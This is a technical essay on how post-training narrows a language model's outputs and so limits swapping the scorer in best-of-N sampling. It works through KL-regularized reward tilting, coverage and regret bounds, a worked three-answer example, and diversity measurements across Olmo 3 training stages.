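# Entropy collapse in post-trained language models as a limit on swapping objectives at inference time

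## What does it mean to swap a model's objective at inference time?

A large language model writes text by sampling. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The same prompt therefore gives different answers on different runs. Engineers use this by having the model, called the generator, write several answers and a second program, called the scorer, pick one. The scorer picks at inference time, which means while the system is in use, after training has ended.

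An objective swap replaces the scorer that selects among a generator's drafts and leaves the generator's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. Suppose a user asks for a description of a harbor at dawn and the generator writes sixteen. The first scorer counts words, and the system returns the shortest draft, a single line of eleven words. Someone then replaces that scorer with a reward model, a neural network that predicts a rating, in this case how vivid readers would find a passage. From the same sixteen drafts, the system now returns a long one that mentions gulls and diesel fumes. The swap has changed the system's objective from brevity to vividness.

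The swap worked because the drafts differed in length and in vividness. Most models in public use first learn to predict text and then go through post-training, in which developers train them to follow instructions, suit human raters and solve problems correctly. Post-training tends to make a model's samples more alike. Researchers often track this change through entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, and call a sharp fall entropy collapse. If the sixteen drafts had been nearly identical, choosing by vividness would have returned much the same text as choosing by word count.

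### A planner with a replaceable goal

The idea that one could change a system's goal and keep its competence predates language models. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with few exceptions, how intelligent an agent is places no limit in principle on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and by a final goal he meant something an agent pursues for its own sake. He allowed for a few weak constraints. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

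The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, but that the usual case for existential risk from AI also needs a premise about general intelligence. The two premises therefore can't be combined, because they concern different kinds of intelligence. This objection doesn't challenge the thesis as a claim about instrumental intelligence, which is the claim relevant to generators and scorers.

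The most direct argument for it describes a machine in which the goal is a separate part. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong starts with an agent that has an explicit utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The agent predicts what each possible action would bring about and takes the one with the highest expected utility. The predicting and planning work the same way whatever the utility function contains, so a builder can replace one function with another. Armstrong then makes the same argument with an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about consequences. He attaches it to a human-level agent with some goal G. The agent asks the oracle what each of its options would lead to and chooses the one that best serves G, so the pair amounts to a superintelligent system with goal G. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky appeals to mathematical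 specifications of idealized agents, all of which leave the choice of utility function open, though most of them would need far too much computation to run.

None of this shows that the swap is easy in a real system. Bostrom said in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. Armstrong concedes that some designs, including neural networks, are not built around a utility function that one could remove. The blog essay *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that someone could build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a system can switch goals while it operates. A planner with a separate world model, search procedure and reward function is orthogonal at runtime. But planning afresh at every step takes a great deal of computation,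 so engineers usually train a policy instead, a network that maps situations directly to actions and has in effect stored the results of planning for one reward function. This makes the policy less flexible, and if it learned under reward A, it may do very badly when the reward changes to B.

Best-of-N sampling looks like a cheap way to get runtime orthogonality back. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write it as a three-line algorithm. For a prompt x, a generator π and a scorer r:

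1. Draw N answers y₁, …, y_N independently from π(· | x).
2. Compute the scores r(x, y₁), …, r(x, y_N).
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

The objective enters only through r, so r can change without any change to the generator. The scorer can be almost anything that outputs a number. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) mentions models of human preference and measures of correctness in mathematics and code. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

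Best-of-N, however, reverses the roles in Armstrong's oracle construction. In that construction, the component that holds the goal decides which options to ask about, and the powerful component evaluates them. In best-of-N, the powerful component writes the options, and a scorer applies the goal afterwards. A planner can search for plans that suit a new utility function, but a new scorer doesn't change what the generator writes. So best-of-N is a working case of the planner-plus-objective design only to the extent that the generator is objective-neutral, meaning that very different objectives take about the same number of samples to satisfy. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, might be closer to objective-neutral than post-trained ones, but that needs separate evidence.

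### What each stage of training rewards

How neutral a generator is should depend on what its training rewarded. Developers first train a network to predict the next token. They run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. This stage produces a base model and rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are good answers. For example, the base model of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release a copy from every stage, was trained on 6 trillion tokens and then another 100 billion in a second phase, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Base models make awkward assistants because they may continue a request as if it were the start of a document instead of answering it.

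Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on example answers, rewarding the model for giving each token of those answers high probability. The examples can come from people or from other models. For Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, they were about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The language model then generates answers, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually subtract from the reward a KL penalty that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, typically the model before RLHF. The same reward model can serve as the scorer in best-of-N. RLHF builds the preferences into the generator's weights,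 where they are hard to remove, whereas best-of-N keeps them in a separate scorer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. Olmo 3 Think's DPO stage used about 200,000 such pairs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgment of taste with an automatic check and rewards any answer that passes, such as a final number that matches the known solution or a program that runs correctly on a set of tests. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DyJR* (2026) summarizes and proposes to modify. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer gets an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the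 group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, those two get about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training then makes the first two more likely and the rest less likely. The two correct answers get the same advantage whether they used the same method or different ones.

Developers combine these stages in different ways. Olmo 3 Think went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, while the related RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The term "post-trained model" covers all such cases.

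### Entropy, wording and meaning

For a next-token distribution that gives probability p(z) to each token z, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Take four candidate tokens with probability 0.25 each. With natural logarithms the entropy is log 4, about 1.39. Now let one token have probability 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each: the entropy drops to about 0.17. Raising e to the power of the entropy turns it into an effective number of choices, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

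Papers usually report an average of this quantity over many positions in many answers. *DLER* (2025), a study of training models to reason more briefly, found that most tokens in a chain of reasoning have low entropy and a small fraction have high entropy, typically where a new step begins. A model could therefore lose most of its high-entropy decision points with only a modest change in the average.

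The entropy of a whole answer also depends on its length, because entropy accumulates token by token. A model that writes more can therefore become more predictable at each token but less predictable over the whole answer. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, found this in Google's Gemma-3-12B. On story prompts, its effective number of choices per token fell from 8.7 in the base version to 2.2 in the instruction-tuned version, yet the total entropy of a story rose by about 29 percent. On mathematics and coding prompts, both measures fell.

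Even the entropy of whole answers reveals little about what the answers mean. Suppose a model asked about a timetable writes "The ferry leaves at nine" half the time and "Departure is at nine o'clock" the other half. Its entropy over exact sentences is log 2, about 0.69, although both sentences mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy for such cases. The method samples several answers, uses a second model to group those that imply each other, and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. Both ferry answers fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is zero. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and so have zero semantic entropy, while assigning low probability to the tokens it writes.

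Token entropy, variety of wording and variety of meaning are three different quantities. Token entropy seems to track variety of wording fairly well, at least within a training run. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model under four settings that held entropy at different levels, and found an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between entropy and the share of distinct word sequences in the answers.

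Variety of meaning can fall while variety of wording rises. Karouzos and colleagues had each Olmo 3 model write sixteen answers per prompt and measured both. On creative-writing prompts, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model. The score for variety of meaning, which is the average distance between numerical representations of the stories' content, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only wording would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse. The meaning score also misses some differences, since the Think stories still scored as distinct from one another on a test for logical contradiction.

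Cheng and colleagues found that, at equal length and average token entropy, their fine-tuned models showed less variety of meaning than the base models did. In their regressions, though, variety of meaning rose nearly three times as steeply with token entropy after fine-tuning as before. The difference in slope suggests that one cannot read the same entropy figure in the same way for a base model and its post-trained version.

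The kind of diversity an objective swap needs depends on the new objective. A scorer for formal tone can work with answers that differ only in wording, but one that favors a different proof or a different side of a political argument needs answers that differ in substance. Those answers must also be good enough to use. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference-tuned models often look less diverse than base models on ordinary measures, but produce a wider range of meanings when only answers above a quality threshold are counted.

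### Counting what the samples contain

Where a computer can mark answers right or wrong, there is a simple way to ask whether a generator's samples contain what one is looking for. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability p, then all k independent samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem

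pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 5 percent with one sample, 64 percent with twenty, and over 99 percent with a hundred. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this chance over its problems, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out. Because of the averaging, which of two models scores higher can depend on the number of samples. On a test of two problems, if model A always solves the first and never the second, it scores 50 percent however many samples it gets. If model B solves each problem 30 percent of the time, it scores 30 percent with one sample and 97 percent with ten.

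In practice p is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the programming model Codex, showed that plugging in an estimate gives a result that is too low on average. The paper's method is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k of the samples, picked at random without replacement, would include at least one correct one: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of ten samples is correct and k is 5, this gives 50 percent, while plugging in 0.1 for p gives 41 percent.

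Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) note in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward of best-of-k is exactly pass@k. Pass@k is therefore a ceiling on best-of-N, which it would reach with a scorer that never erred. Huang and colleagues prove that with an imperfect scorer, a large enough N makes results worse, because a wider search turns up more answers that score well by mistake. Sriraman and Block (2026) reply in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that a well-chosen N makes the method optimal under mild conditions if it is judged by win rate, meaning how often an answer beats a rival in a direct comparison. This dispute is about how well a scorer picks from the candidates, but even a perfect scorer needs a good candidate among them.

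The formula carries over to an objective swap if p stands for the chance that a single sample scores well under the new objective. The less often the generator produces such answers, the more samples the swap needs. Mahajan and colleagues give an example with five equally likely types of solution. Five samples include all five types only 3.84 percent of the time. They include any one particular type about 67 percent of the time, which may be good enough if the new objective favors that type. If training has cut the type's probability from 20 percent to 1 percent, the chance that five samples include it falls to about 5 percent.

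Post-training is a concern because a scorer can only return what the generator sampled. If post-training has left the generator with one way of describing a harbor, sixteen drafts will differ only slightly, and a scorer for vividness will still rank them and return the top one, even if none is vivid.

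## What must a generator supply for a new scorer to work?

The number of samples needed to switch to a new objective depends on the chance that a single sample scores well under it. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, call this chance γ and note that (1/γ) · log(1/ε) samples are enough to include a good answer with probability at least 1 − ε. For a 95 percent chance of including a good answer, that is about 30 samples if one in ten is good and about 3,000 if one in a thousand is.

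The theory assumes a generator that is already fairly good, so it takes γ as given. But γ depends on both the generator and the scorer, so replacing the scorer changes it. Training the generator on an earlier objective also changes γ, and one can calculate the change if that training used a KL penalty.

### The distribution that training aims for

RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the distribution q over answers that makes

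E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q‖ref)

as large as possible. The first term is the average reward of answers drawn from q. In the second, ref is the reference model, and KL(q‖ref) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/ref(y)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

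The best q is

q*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. One can derive this with Lagrange multipliers, but Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gets there with less machinery. By the definition of q*, the logarithm of q(y)/q*(y) equals log(q(y)/ref(y)) − r(y)/β + log Z. Average this over answers drawn from q, multiply by β and rearrange:

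E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q‖ref) = β log Z − β · KL(q‖q*).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β log Z doesn't depend on q and the divergence can't be negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens at q = q*. Physicists call a distribution of this form a Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. DPO builds on the same formula.

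*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this kind of training as preserving the starting model and tilting it exponentially by the reward. Any answer that was possible before remains possible, but the tilt can be very steep.

Suppose a base model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Training rewards them with 1, 0.5 and 0, and β is 0.2. The formula multiplies A's probability by e⁵, about 148, B's by e^2.5, about 12, and C's by 1. The products are 89.05, 3.65 and 0.10, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.960, 0.039 and 0.0011. The table shows the probabilities that a new scorer favoring C would have to work with at this β and two others.

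| Generator | A | B | C | Chance of a C in 16 samples | Samples for a 95% chance of a C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 81% | 29 |
| Trained, β = 1 | 0.733 | 0.222 | 0.045 | 52% | 66 |
| Trained, β = 0.2 | 0.960 | 0.039 | 0.0011 | 1.7% | about 2,780 |
| Trained, β = 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.0000075 | 0.01% | about 397,000 |

At β = 0.2, training has made the swap require almost a hundred times as many samples. Halving β again makes C another 143 times rarer. This can happen even when training works as intended. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that under common settings, such as a weak KL penalty, training's target distribution is itself concentrated.

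The KL penalty doesn't protect C because the divergence is an average over the answers that the trained model writes, and the trained model hardly ever writes C. When β = 0.2, the total divergence from the base model is only 0.37 nats, and C's near-disappearance accounts for almost none of it. A developer who saw such a small divergence during training could easily conclude that the model had kept most of its range.

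Real training only approximates this optimum, and real prompts have far more than three possible answers. The example shows the mechanism, but the size of the effect in actual models has to be measured.

### A new scorer adds to the old objective

The same formula shows what happens when a new reward goes on top of a trained model. Tilting the trained distribution by exp(r_new(y)/β) gives

trained(y) · exp(r_new(y)/β) ∝ ref(y) · exp((r_old(y) + r_new(y))/β),

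where ∝ means "proportional to". The old reward is still in the exponent, so the combined system pursues the sum of the two objectives.

Suppose the new reward in the example is 1 for C and 0 for the others. The totals are then 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. Since A and C tie, their odds return to the base model's 6 to 1, and C gets about 14 percent of the probability. If the new reward were applied directly to the base model, C would get 94 percent.

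Best-of-N closely approximates this tilt. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives its exact distribution when no two answers have the same score. Best-of-N returns answer y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, where F(y) is the chance that one sample scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Both chances depend on the generator's own distribution, so the effects of its training carry over to the answers best-of-N returns. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves, for an idealized generator, that best-of-N and the exponential tilt become nearly the same as outputs grow long, if N grows exponentially with their length. Raising N works roughly like lowering β for the new reward alone. The old training made C unlikely but not impossible, so with enough samples the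 new scorer will outweigh the old objective.

Some developers stack objectives on purpose. The method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) puts several rewards in the exponent on top of a model that already has preference training, and maximizes one, such as helpfulness, while holding others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. The extra factor is useful to a developer who wants safety training to survive a change of scorer, but it is a defect in an objective swap because the operator believes the system is optimizing r_new alone when it is optimizing r_old + r_new.

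### What a true swap would need

If stacking adds the old reward, a real swap has to subtract it. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, derive the factor that does this. Solving the optimum for the reward gives

r_old(y) = β log(old(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z_old,

where old is the model trained on the old reward. The same equation holds for new, the model that training on r_new would have produced from the same reference model. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels ref and leaves

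new(y) = old(y) · exp((r_new(y) − r_old(y))/β) · Z_old/Z_new.

The correct weight for an answer is exp((r_new − r_old)/β), whereas a naive swap uses exp(r_new/β). In the example, the correct weights are e⁻⁵ for A, e^−2.5 for B and e⁵ for C. Applying them to the trained model's probabilities gives C a probability of 94 percent, the same as if the old training had never happened.

Using this factor requires knowing r_old. The developer who trained the model may still have the reward model, but someone who only downloads the weights often won't. If they have the reference model, they can use the first equation to recover r_old, up to a constant, from the ratio old(y)/ref(y). The correct weight then becomes (ref(y)/old(y)) · exp(r_new(y)/β), and the trained model's probabilities cancel out when this weight multiplies old(y).

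Other methods use the same ratio to strengthen or weaken an old objective. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) raises old(y)/ref(y) to a power λ and multiplies it by ref(y), which gives the model that training with β/λ would have produced. Setting λ = 0.2 turns the table's β = 0.2 row into the β = 1 row and raises C from 0.1 percent to 4.5 percent. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) likewise combines the two models' outputs at each token.

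*REAR* (2026) doesn't need a reference model. It compares the trained model's probabilities with and without a stated preference in the input, and uses the difference to strengthen or weaken that preference. This works for a preference that the prompt can switch on and off. The method can't remove a reward that shaped the model's answers in both conditions, because that reward keeps its full weight when the two sets of probabilities are combined.

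Even with the exact factor, reweighting cannot recover an answer that was never sampled. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a decoding method built on the identity. It estimates the new objective's value by drawing continuations from the old model and reweighting them. In the A, B, C example, sixteen draws from the trained model contain no C about 98% of the time, and the correct weights then only shift probability between A and B. Their method works token by token, which helps, but at each step it considers only ten candidate tokens sampled from the old model.

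The reference model in these papers is also usually the model after SFT. Undoing the later training therefore restores that model, along with any narrowing SFT caused.

### Coverage when the scorer makes mistakes

So far the new scorer has recognized C whenever it appeared. Real scorers err, and Huang and colleagues show that rare answers make their errors more costly. They measure rarity with a coverage coefficient. For a generator π and a target policy π*, meaning the distribution of answers one would like to get, it is

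C(π*) = E_{y∼π*}[π*(y)/π(y)].

The coverage coefficient is how many times more likely an answer is under the target policy than under the generator, averaged over the answers that the target policy gives. A low coefficient means good coverage.

For a policy that always answers C, the coefficient rises from 1/0.10 = 10 with the base model to about 928 with the β = 0.2 model. For a policy that always answers A, it falls from 1.7 to 1.04. Training therefore improved coverage of A, which had the highest reward, but made coverage of C, which had the lowest, much worse.

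Huang and colleagues then prove a lower bound on regret, the amount by which a method's expected true reward falls short of the target policy's. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error over the generator's own samples. Take any selection method and any coverage level C* from 16 up to the highest that the generator allows. There is then some true reward, some scorer with error no larger than ε² and some target policy with coefficient at most C* for which the regret is at least

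¼ · √(C* · ε²).

More samples don't help, since the bound holds for any amount of computation.

The example shows where such a bound comes from. Suppose C's true value is 1, and a scorer rates it 0 but gets A and B exactly right. On the base model's samples, the mean squared error is 0.1, which a developer would probably notice. On the trained model's samples, it is only about 0.001, because C makes up so little of the average. The scorer therefore does very well on the usual test despite being completely wrong about C, the one answer that matters. Multiplying the error on the trained model's samples by the coefficient of 928 gives 1, the size of the mistake on C, and the unavoidable worst-case loss under the bound is a quarter of that.

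This is a worst-case bound, so a particular scorer may do much better. The bound also does not allow a direct comparison of the two generators, because the base model's coefficient of 10 is below the range the theorem covers.

Rarity also makes a good scorer harder to train. In the set-up of Hanneke and colleagues, the scorer learns from batches of labeled answers that the generator wrote, each as large as the batch it will later choose from. For the trained model and a 95 percent target, that would mean about 2,780 labeled answers per training prompt.

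An obvious response is to draw more samples. Huang and colleagues' analysis of best-of-N explains why this eventually backfires. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough N, the regret is at most a constant times

C(π*) · log(1/ε)/N + √(N · ε²).

The first term reflects the risk that a batch contains nothing good, and it shrinks as N grows. The second reflects answers that the scorer overrates, and it grows with N. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret grows with √N, so a tighter proof could not eliminate the second term.

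Suppose that both the base model and the β = 0.2 model also produce a fourth, garbled answer D once in 2,000 samples, at A's expense, and that the new scorer mistakenly ranks D above C. With the base model, 29 samples give a 95 percent chance of at least one C. D appears in only 1.4 percent of such batches, so the system returns C 94 percent of the time. The trained model needs about 2,780 samples for the same chance of a C, and D appears in 75 percent of batches that size, so the system returns C only 24 percent of the time. Even with the best batch size for the trained model, about 1,070, the system returns C only 40 percent of the time. The same scoring mistake matters much more after training because finding C takes many more samples.

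Huang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, with a public reward model as the scorer. Accuracy improved as N increased and then declined, even though the scores of the chosen answers stayed high. Their alternative algorithm samples among answers whose scores exceed a threshold, rather than taking the top one, and uses weights that limit how strongly it can favor a rare answer. Its regret matches the lower bound up to a constant, and its performance guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. The bound still depends on the coverage coefficient, so better selection removes the penalty for oversampling but not the penalty for a generator that rarely writes the right answer.

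### How far selection can move a distribution

One can also treat best-of-N as a new distribution and ask how far it lies from the generator's own. A formula common in the literature says that the KL divergence between them is

log N − (N − 1)/N.

Beirami and colleagues proved that log N − (N − 1)/N, the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the generator, is only an upper bound. The bound is 1.84 nats for 16 samples and 5.91 nats for 1,000. At large N, each doubling of N raises it by about 0.69 nats.

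A system that always returned C would have a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the base model and 6.83 nats from the β = 0.2 model. Under the bound, best-of-N needs at least about 26 samples to move that far from the base model and about 2,500 to move that far from the β = 0.2 model. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the distance. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same relationship when it compares training under a KL limit of Δ nats with best-of-N at N = exp(Δ). Training makes the shift once, but best-of-N has to draw N samples for every prompt.

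The actual divergence can be much smaller than the bound. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. As N grows, best-of-N returns the higher-scoring answer almost every time, and the divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), but the bound keeps increasing. The bound is accurate when the N samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, which isn't the case for a generator that has collapsed onto a few answers.

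The example of A, B and C shows how large the gap can be. With a scorer that gives C a 1 and the others a 0, best-of-16 moves the base model by 1.42 nats but the trained model by only 0.03, although the bound is 1.84 for both. Most batches from the trained model contain only A and B, which the scorer rates equally, so selection has almost no effect.

Sriraman and Block prove a simpler limit: best-of-N can't raise any answer's probability more than N-fold. Sixteen samples can therefore raise the probability of C from 0.11 percent to at most 1.72 percent, and they raise it to 1.71 percent. Selection is close to its limit here, but it still almost never returns C, the answer the new objective favors.

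### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block defend best-of-N under specific conditions, which determine whether their defense softens this conclusion. They start from the observation that the pairwise comparisons behind most reward models show which of two answers is better but give little information about numerical value. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error a great deal, but best-of-N still picks the same answers. They therefore measure a scorer's error by how often it misjudges a pair of answers drawn from the generator, and they measure success by win rate.

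They show that best-of-N's regret is at most a constant times N · ε · log(1/ε), plus a coverage term, where ε is this pairwise error. The coverage term measures how much of the target policy cannot be reached when no answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of N/log(1/ε). They also prove a lower bound of nearly the same form for every selection method, so well-tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

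The result is useful only if the pairwise error is small and N is chosen well. If N is too large, best-of-N again picks answers that the scorer overrates. The lower bound also assumes a non-atomic generator, one that gives no single answer a positive probability. This is approximately true for long, varied texts, where any exact wording is extremely unlikely, but not for a model that writes A 96 percent of the time. The proof that nothing beats best-of-N is therefore least applicable to a collapsed generator, although the guarantee for best-of-N itself doesn't need the assumption.

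Sriraman and Block disagree with Huang and colleagues over graded rewards. When answers are simply right or wrong, expected reward and win rate are the same measure up to a constant, and both analyses find tuned best-of-N close to optimal. With graded rewards, a very high value on a rare answer can dominate the expected reward but hardly affects the win rate. Win rate, Sriraman and Block's measure, seems the better fit for style or tone, which people judge by comparison. Expected reward better describes an objective that puts most of its value on a few exceptional answers.

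By both measures, the swap to C fails with the trained model. If no answer's probability can rise more than sixteenfold, the coverage term for a policy that always answers C is zero with the base model and 0.98 out of a possible 1 with the trained model. Counting ties as half, best-of-16 beats a single sample from the same generator 86 percent of the time with the base model and 51 percent with the trained one. Beirami and colleagues prove that this win rate cannot exceed N/(N + 1), which is 94 percent for sixteen samples. Sriraman and Block show that, even with a perfect scorer, reaching a target that needs an M-fold increase in probability takes on the order of M samples in some cases.

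They do propose a variant that avoids overselection by choosing at random from the top-scoring 1/M of the samples. With M = 16, it would return C from the trained model 1.7 percent of the time. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that the best selection rule depends on how often a prompt yields unusually high scores, and adjusts the rule for each prompt. These refinements matter once the batch contains good candidates.

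### Why entropy is only a proxy

These results all depend on how much probability the generator gives to the answers that the new scorer favors. Entropy does not measure this, because it is calculated from the probabilities alone, regardless of which answer each one belongs to.

In the example, training cuts the entropy over answers from 0.90 to 0.17. If the probabilities of A and C were swapped, the model would write C 96 percent of the time and A 0.11 percent. The entropy would still be 0.17, but nearly every sample would be the C that the new scorer requires. A third model might give A and B 49.95 percent each and C 0.1 percent. Its entropy would be 0.70, four times that of the trained model, but it would take about 3,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of getting a C.

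*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case about pre-training, where the standard measure of progress is cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving the actual text a low probability. The paper defines a coverage profile as the share of a target policy's answers that are at least N times more likely under the target than under the model. If the target always answers C and N = 16, the profile is 0 for the base model and 1 for the trained one. The paper proves that a low coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

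Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph-reasoning task. During training, the KL divergence from the data kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N, coverage better predicted whether at least one of N samples would be correct. KL divergence is an average, so it can improve while rare answers, which barely affect it, become rarer. They didn't study the entropy of post-trained models, but entropy is also an average and has the same limitation.

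Entropy is still informative when nobody knows what a future scorer will favor. Probabilities sum to one, so at most twenty answers can each have a probability of 5 percent or more, and a model with very low entropy over whole answers puts nearly all the probability on one or two. Most objectives that call for some other specific answer will then require many samples. When the new scorer already exists, it is better to draw answers from the generator and count how many score well. This test needs a large sample. A hundred samples from the trained model contain no C about nine times in ten, so the absence of C doesn't show whether it is rare or impossible.

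## How much do fine-tuning and preference training narrow a model's answers?

The calculation with answers A, B and C shows that preference training can make an answer a hundred times rarer, but not that real training does so. Testing this requires sampling many answers to the same prompts from a model before and after training. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made one of the early controlled comparisons in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model, to summarize Reddit posts, and then trained the fine-tuned model further with RLHF. The fine-tuned model and the RLHF model each wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

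The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's. On a third measure, which counts how often answers contradict or imply one another, the two models scored about the same.

Kirk and colleagues also took one summary of each post and measured how varied that set was. The RLHF model's summaries were again less varied, though by a much smaller margin, and they took this as evidence that RLHF gives a model a style that it uses whatever the input. Best-of-16 sampling, which draws sixteen summaries from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, gave summaries that varied across posts about as much as the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones, or more. With GPT-4 as judge, these summaries also beat human-written ones more often than the RLHF model's did. So on this task, keeping the objective in a separate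 scorer gave better summaries without making them more alike across posts, though it took sixteen times as much sampling.

The comparison started from the fine-tuned model, so it couldn't show how much diversity SFT had already removed. Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful differences in diversity among models trained to follow general instructions, and suspected that their measures worked poorly on long answers. Later work that started from the base model found that SFT can account for most of the loss.

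### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt, usually for 500 prompts per task. Where a model reasoned before answering, they deleted the reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows how much their score for variety of meaning changed on average at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

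| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (six models) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

They also computed a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set effectively contains. For sixteen answers, it ranges from 1 when all are identical to 16 when they have nothing in common. The average fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Think scored 1.3. A scorer therefore has more variety to choose from among the base model's drafts, but even those sixteen drafts average the equivalent of only about 3.4 distinct answers.

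Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came in SFT, when it learned to imitate worked solutions from two other models. A model that copies two similar teachers ends up with roughly their combined range of answers. The loss was largest on news summaries (80 percent on the XSum dataset) and smallest on tests of following precise instructions (45 percent). DPO then removed only 4 more points.

Results from the Instruct line suggest that some of this loss is reversible. Its SFT stage started from the Think model after that model's own SFT stage, and used about 2.2 million more examples from a wider set of sources. On average, diversity rose from 38 percent to 62 percent of the base level. Karouzos and colleagues plausibly attribute the increase to the breadth of the data, but the new examples also left out the reasoning text and added calls to external software, and no run changed only the number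 of teachers.

DPO took away much of what Instruct had regained, an average of 23 points. The effect varied widely by task, as DPO removed 53 points on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles but added 21 on GSM8K. The reinforcement learning that followed removed 37 points on GSM8K, where it rewarded correct final answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* tracked a separate series of models through each stage and also found that SFT and reward-based training affect diversity differently.

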